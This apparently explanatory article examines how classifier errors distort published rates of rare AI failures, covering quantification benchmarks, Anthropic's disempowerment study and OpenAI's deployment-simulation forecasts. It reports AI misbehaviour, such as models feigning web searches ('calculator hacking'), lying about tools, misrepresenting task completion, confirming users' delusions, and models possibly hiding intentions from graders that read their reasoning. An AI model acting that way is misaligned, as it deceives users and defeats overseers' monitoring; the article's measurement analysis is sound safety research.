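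LeQua ranked the teams by relative absolute error (RAE), which gives more weight to errors at low prevalence. If a method's absolute error were the same at every prevalence, the 1% of samples with a prevalence below 1% would account for roughly 30% of that class's relative error. But those samples contain at most two reviews of the class, so the smoothing constant largely determines their scores.

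### How the protocol changed a ranking

In 2016, Gao and Sebastiani compared eight methods for estimating the shares of positive, neutral and negative tweets. They used the natural protocol on 11 datasets, with one test sample each. Moreo and Sebastiani repeated the comparison on the same datasets with the artificial protocol. They varied each class's share in steps of 5 percentage points, which gives 231 combinations, and drew 25 samples of 100 tweets for each combination, for a total of 5,775 test samples per dataset.

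The table gives average ranks by absolute error for five of the eight methods, where 1 is best:

| Method | Natural protocol | Artificial protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic count | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Adjusted probabilistic count | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted count | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Classify-and-count | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 5.5 | 1.6 |

In the new study, the probabilistic count fell from the best average rank to the worst of the eight methods, while expectation-maximisation rose to joint first. The absolute difference between training and test shares averaged 0.03 in the original study and 0.235 in the new one. Methods that do not correct for a change in prevalence did well only when prevalence hardly changed.

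The new ranking is more relevant for a developer with enriched data. In the running example, prevalence differs by 0.199 between the validation set and deployment. But the lowest nonzero rate in the new test was 5%.

The relative errors are also hard to interpret because at least one class was absent in 60 of the 231 combinations. If a method estimated such a class at 10%, that error alone would give the sample an RAE of 6.7. The average RAE over all samples was 0.5 for expectation-maximisation and 3.7 for the probabilistic count, so the samples with an absent class may account for much of the difference.

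### The largest comparison

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2025) covers 24 methods and 40 datasets in more than five million runs. For the two-class tests, the researchers combined six training prevalences from 5% to 90% with 12 test prevalences from 0% to 90%, and drew new training and test samples ten times for each setting. All methods that needed a classifier used logistic regression.

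No method won everywhere. Median Sweep, Forman's mixture model, HDy, DyS, MAX and Friedman's method formed a leading group. These are the averages for some of the methods, with absolute errors converted to the error in prevalence:

| Method | Absolute error (percentage points) | NKLD |
|---|---|---|
| Median Sweep | 4.4 | 0.040 |
| Forman's mixture model | 4.5 | 0.047 |
| MAX | 4.9 | 0.037 |
| HDy | 5.4 | 0.039 |
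| T50 | 6.6 | 0.082 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 6.7 | 0.075 |
| Adjusted count | 16.2 | 0.254 |
| Classify-and-count | 26.5 | 0.300 |

Even the lowest average error is 44 times the failure rate in the running example. MAX also beats T50 on both measures, whereas T50 does better in the running example. Ten of the 12 test prevalences were at least 5%, one was 1% and one was zero, and the looser threshold works better at most of them.

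Some of the datasets were too small to test a rate of 0.1%. The smallest had 569 items, so a single failure would be a rate of 0.18%.

Different methods did best in tests with three to five classes. HDx, which compares distributions of the input features instead of classifier scores, had the lowest average error on both measures. Methods that treat each class separately as "this class or not" did much worse. The methods that did best with two classes may therefore not work as well for a developer who tracks several types of failure, though no class in these tests had a share between zero and 5%.

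The researchers also ran all 24 methods on the LeQua 2022 data. With default settings, DyS and Median Sweep did best on the two-class task. After the researchers tuned each method on the competition's 1,000 development samples, expectation-maximisation did best. Those samples had the same uniform spread of prevalences as the test samples, so the tuning favoured settings that work across the whole range.

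### The LeQua competitions

LeQua 2022 had four tasks. Two supplied the reviews as numerical vectors and two as raw text, and each pair had one task with two classes and one with 28. González (2022) entered a deep-learning method and came second in both vector tasks, third in the two-class text task and first in the 28-class text task. The workshop programme also lists a regularised version of expectation-maximisation and an early version of Continuous Sweep.

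LeQua 2024 kept a two-class task and a multiclass task under label shift, and added one with ordered classes. According to an example script in QuaPy, its fourth task is binary quantification with both covariate shift and label shift. That task is closer to deployment, where the subjects of users' requests and the failure rate can change together. Good results under label shift alone are weak evidence of how a method would handle both shifts at once.

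### A test for rare failures

Researchers who want to compare methods for rare failures could space the test prevalences by factors of ten and report each result separately. The table does this for the running example's classifier, with a million outputs in each sample and a new validation set of 500 failures and 2,000 non-failures each time. The strict threshold has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The entries are average absolute errors in failures per million, with negative estimates clipped to zero:

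| True failures per million | Always zero | Classify-and-count | Adjusted count, original threshold | Adjusted count, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 700 | 160 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,990 | 750 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,895 | 1,070 | 310 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,950 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,500 | 1,760 | 3,600 |

A uniform spread of prevalences would favour the original threshold, because nearly all the samples would have a higher prevalence than the bottom row. The strict threshold is better in every row except the bottom one. At 100 failures per million, a baseline that always estimates zero beats every method in the table, which means that this validation set is too small to measure such a low rate with any of them.

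The test samples need to be large. With 250 outputs per sample, random variation in the number of flags alone would give the adjusted count a standard error of about 5,400 failures per million at the original threshold. That would hide the error that comes from the validation set.

Researchers should draw a new validation set for each trial and keep these sets small, as they are in practice. LeQua 2022 supplied one training set of 5,000 labelled reviews for all 5,000 two-class test samples. A similar test with rare failures would measure f only once for all 5,000 samples, even though error in the measured f is the main source of error.

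To build such a test, researchers could treat a large pool of labelled outputs as the whole population and draw both validation sets and deployment samples from it. They would then know t and f exactly. But the pool must contain enough high-scoring non-failures to test strict thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 20,000 non-failures would produce only about two false flags. The labels must also be very accurate. If one supposed non-failure in 1,000 were really a failure, a test sample with a nominal failure rate of 0.1% would have a true rate of about 0.2%.

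Researchers should report the coverage of each method's intervals beside its error. At 1,000 failures per million, researchers who compared only errors would choose the strict threshold and miss that only about a third of its usual 95% intervals contain the true rate. The same table should include the intervals' average width, because an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the true rate. With 1,000 validation sets at each prevalence, researchers could measure a coverage of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

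## Published failure rates from deployed AI systems

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several failure rates from real use. Most are far below 1%, so even a tiny false-positive rate could account for much of the failures counted. Neither company reports correcting its figures for classifier errors.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations at random from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. The most common severe type, reality distortion potential (for example, when Claude confirms a delusion), appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140.

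Two Claude models classified the conversations. Haiku 4.5 screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233 (7.35%). Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The published rate is the number rated severe divided by the number sampled.

The study's 95% intervals come from the Wilson method, a formula for proportions that stays reliable when the count is small. For a rate of 0.076%, the interval is about 0.072% to 0.081%. It reflects only the random variation from sampling conversations, not errors in the ratings.

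A reader of the announcement objected that the false-positive rate alone might exceed such a low figure, because a person would probably misread more than one harmless conversation in 1,000 as deeply manipulative. The classifier's false-positive rate must have been lower than that, since a rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 1,500 false flags and the classifier raised only 1,140 flags in all. But a rate of 0.038%, or one in about 2,600 conversations, would still explain half of those flags.

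Sharma and colleagues note that the screen may reduce false positives, though they did not formally evaluate this. Opus can wrongly flag only conversations that pass the screen, so to produce 570 false flags it would have to wrongly rate 0.52% of those conversations as severe, or about one in 190. An error rate of that size is plausible because the screen removes the conversations that are easiest to rate.

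The validation could not exclude a false-positive rate of 0.52%. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for types of disempowerment potential and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. But only 50 of the ratings concern reality distortion. Even if none of those conversations were severe and Opus rated none of them severe, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 6% by the rule of three. Pooling all 350 ratings would lower the limit only to 0.86%. Excluding 0.52% would take about 580 screened conversations without severe potential, none of them rated severe by Opus.

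The 50 conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the researchers added extra conversations that their initial classifiers had rated severe. Selecting by a classifier's rating, unlike selecting by the true label, picks out failures that classifiers catch and non-failures that they wrongly flag. This would tend to make both t and f too high, so a developer could not safely use them in the adjusted count.

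Agreement within one level is weak evidence that the severe count is accurate, because a moderate case rated severe still counts as agreement. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, moderate reality distortion potential occurs in about 1 in 245 conversations, more than five times as often as severe. If Opus confuses these two levels 9% of the time in each direction, then about 600 of the 7,200 conversations it rated moderate or severe would be truly severe, not the 1,140 it rated severe. With an error rate of just under 16%, there might be no severe cases. Errors of this size are quite possible, since 22% of all ratings in the validation set were off by exactly one level.

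Another of the seven scales, authority projection, shows direct evidence of false positives. It is meant to identify users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but in the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, users cast themselves as Claude's superior. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the classifier.

The screen lowers the count when it wrongly rejects a severe case. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, Haiku, the screening model, rejected 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. If Haiku rejected the same share of severe cases in ordinary traffic, correcting for them would raise the count from 1,140 to about 1,290, which is outside the Wilson interval. However, the test used Opus's ratings as the reference, so Haiku may have been right to reject some of those conversations.

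The easiest check would be to label a sample of the 1,140 flagged conversations and measure the precision. Labeling a hundred would estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. But the study's privacy rules prevented people from reading ordinary conversations. They could read the feedback conversations, but failures may be more common there, so the precision measured on them could not be assumed to hold for ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn that their results "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates".

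### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The prevalence figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 describe users' situations, not failures by the model. For failures in real traffic, it gave only relative reductions after an update to GPT-5. The table sets these beside the reductions measured in tests:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
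| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall on automated tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The last two rows come from deliberately difficult conversations. The reductions on automated tests are calculated from published compliance scores. For psychosis or mania, those scores rose from 27% to 92%. The clinicians compared the update with the older model GPT-4o, and the other two rows compare it with an earlier GPT-5.

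OpenAI published no uncertainty intervals or classifier error rates with these figures. It calls them an initial analysis and warns that they may change significantly as its definitions and methods develop. It also says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. For psychosis or mania, a false-positive rate of one in 20,000 messages would account for half of the message count. To rule out a rate that high, OpenAI would need to test about 60,000 labelled harmless messages and find no false positives.

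The share of users is even more sensitive to false positives, if a user counts as soon as one message is flagged. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and that each user sends 50 messages a week. Only a tenth of the flagged messages would be false. But the chance that a harmless user gets at least one false flag would be

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05%

which is most of the reported 0.07%. The reason is that true flags are likely to cluster in the conversations of a few users, while this calculation scatters the false ones across everybody. If false flags also cluster, for instance among novelists writing about psychosis, the effect would be smaller.

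The reductions in undesired responses are less vulnerable to false positives. If t and f did not change, false positives would have inflated the rates before and after the update by about the same amount, so a measured fall of 65% would mean a true fall of at least 65%. A fall in recall, however, could make the measured reduction larger than the true one. OpenAI uses the same written definitions to teach the model and to track its performance, so the remaining failures may be disproportionately ones that its classifier misses.

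### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues measured failures directly and tried to predict them before release. Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Take real conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Count failures among these responses with a grader, which is a GPT-5 model with a fixed prompt for each of the 20 categories.
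4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real responses and compare the two rates.

The published rates come from about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The sample left out business customers, programmers using the API, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The rates may therefore not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

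To compare a forecast r₁ with a realised rate r₂, they use the symmetric multiplicative error:

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A forecast of half the realised rate and a forecast of twice that rate both score 2, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The ratio is undefined if either count is zero. They therefore apply Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K failures among N responses into a rate of

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

With no failures, the smoothed rate is 0.07 per 100,000 for a sample of 700,000 and 3.5 times as high, 0.25 per 100,000, for a sample of 200,000. For the rarest categories, the score can therefore depend as much on sample size as on the model.

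Across the deployments, the median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
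| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Calculator hacking means that a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become about six times rarer, but it became three times more common. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they compared simulations that differed only in whether the conversations came from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, the largest error was about 2.5.

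In absolute terms, the forecast for fabricated facts was too low by 195 per 100,000, compared with 34 for calculator hacking.

The simulation's forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference follows from how the groups are defined, because a no-change forecast is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A developer also cannot know before release which group a category will belong to.

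The planned statistical test, which used a likelihood score averaged over all 20 categories, showed no advantage for the simulation either (p = 0.66). The researchers had registered their final forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released but before looking at the results. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made the no-change forecast look worse, and the average score favoured the simulation until they corrected it.

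The error bars on the rates show one standard error from sampling, so they would contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time even if the graders made no mistakes. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues neither report t or f for them nor correct the counts.

### When a shared grader's errors cancel

Comparing forecasts with outcomes tests the simulation more than it tests the grader, because the same grader produces both numbers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates behind two measured rates r₁ and r₂. If t and f are the same for both, false flags cancel in the difference r₁ − r₂, as they do in any comparison of two flag rates. The ratio is

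r₁/r₂ = [f + (t − f)p₁] / [f + (t − f)p₂]

False flags drop out of the ratio only if f is zero, and then t cancels as well. A grader that misses half of all failures would halve both rates and leave their ratio unchanged. A grader with false positives puts a floor under both rates, which pulls the ratio toward 1. Suppose that the true rate falls from 10 to 2 per 100,000 and recall is 90%:

| False positives per 100,000 | Measured rate before | Measured rate after | Apparent change |
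|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 5.0-fold |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 3.6-fold |
| 10 | 19.0 | 11.8 | 1.6-fold |
| 100 | 109.0 | 101.8 | 1.1-fold |

The symmetric multiplicative error is a ratio between the forecast and the outcome. False positives add to both, which brings the ratio closer to 1 and makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. They could also explain part of the strong correlation (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) that Williams and colleagues found between forecasts and outcomes across categories, because each category has its own grader prompt and so its own false-positive rate.

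Apart from sampling error, a grader's reported rate cannot be lower than its false-positive rate, so some of the published rates limit how many flags can be false. In the simulation, which gave its worst forecast for calculator hacking, the grader for that behaviour flagged 1.7 per 100,000. If its false-positive rate was the same on real traffic, at least 95% of the 35.2 per 100,000 it flagged there were real. Similarly, the grader for lies about tools flagged only 65.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. If its false-positive rate was the same for GPT-5.4, at least two-thirds of that model's flags were correct. For misrepresenting work completion, all three rates are between 256 and 282, which could mean that the behaviour is stable or that most of the flags are false.

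A grader's errors do not cancel in a comparison between models if they depend on the model. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content on its difficult test prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. The apparent failure rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, caused the change. The same grading mistake on real traffic could make a harmless change in behaviour look like a rise in failures.

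A loss of recall is harder to notice when it affects both the simulation and deployment. For misaligned behaviour such as deception, the graders also read the model's written reasoning. If a new model stopped revealing its intentions there, recall would fall in both settings. The forecast would still match the failure rate measured after release, but both would be too low.

Sharma and colleagues also used a single classifier to track the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which rose across more than 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. A constant false-positive rate cannot produce a rise, but the false-positive rate may have increased as users brought more emotional subjects to Claude. The share also rose within the subjects where it was highest, so the changing mix of subjects cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers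 could not separate changes in the model from changes in who gives feedback or how much users disclose.

### Comparing the two sets of OpenAI figures

OpenAI's 2025 figures for distress and the later failure rates for GPT-5.4 cover similar subjects, so each offers a rough check on the other. If most failures occur in messages where the user shows the relevant signs, failures should be much rarer than those messages. The table gives both per 100,000:

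| Subject | Messages with possible signs, 2025 | Failed responses, GPT-5.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 | 7% |
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 10 | 5.2 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 | 107% |

The first row is plausible. The last row would mean that GPT-5.4 responded badly to every message that showed signs of emotional reliance, even though the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's definitions in 97% of difficult test conversations on that subject.

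The mismatch could have causes other than classifier error. The later figures cover only the GPT-5 models that reason before answering, and people who use those models may differ from ChatGPT users in general. A model can also encourage dependence in a user who has shown no sign of it, and OpenAI cautions that changes in its definitions may mean that measurements from different dates can't be compared. But the mismatch could equally come from low recall in the first measurement or false positives in the second, and telling these explanations apart would require knowing t and f for both classifiers.

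Pinterest's rule is to report an uncorrected rate only when f is below a tenth of that rate. For emotional reliance, this would require an f below about 3 per 100,000, and confirming that would take about 93,000 labelled non-failures with no false flags.

### Rarer failures and newer reports

OpenAI says that its simulation cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Kinds of misalignment that nobody had anticipated must be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, found no new kind, and concluded that none occurred at a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average and would have a 99.5% chance of containing at least ten. The conclusion assumes that the audit always detects a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more. The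 only evidence for this is that, in hindsight, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

One suggestion for measuring rarer failures is to oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct for the bias. LASER, a newer method described on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluation. A failure rate among conversations chosen this way would need the same correction before it could be used to estimate prevalence.

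Sampling rare outputs directly from a model estimates a different quantity from the failure rate in deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) calls its probabilities "controlled reference measures" that depend on an artificial distribution of prompts.

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model went beyond what users intended in agentic coding tests more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". As long as the grader makes the same mistakes on both models, the comparison between them is easier to trust than the absolute rates.
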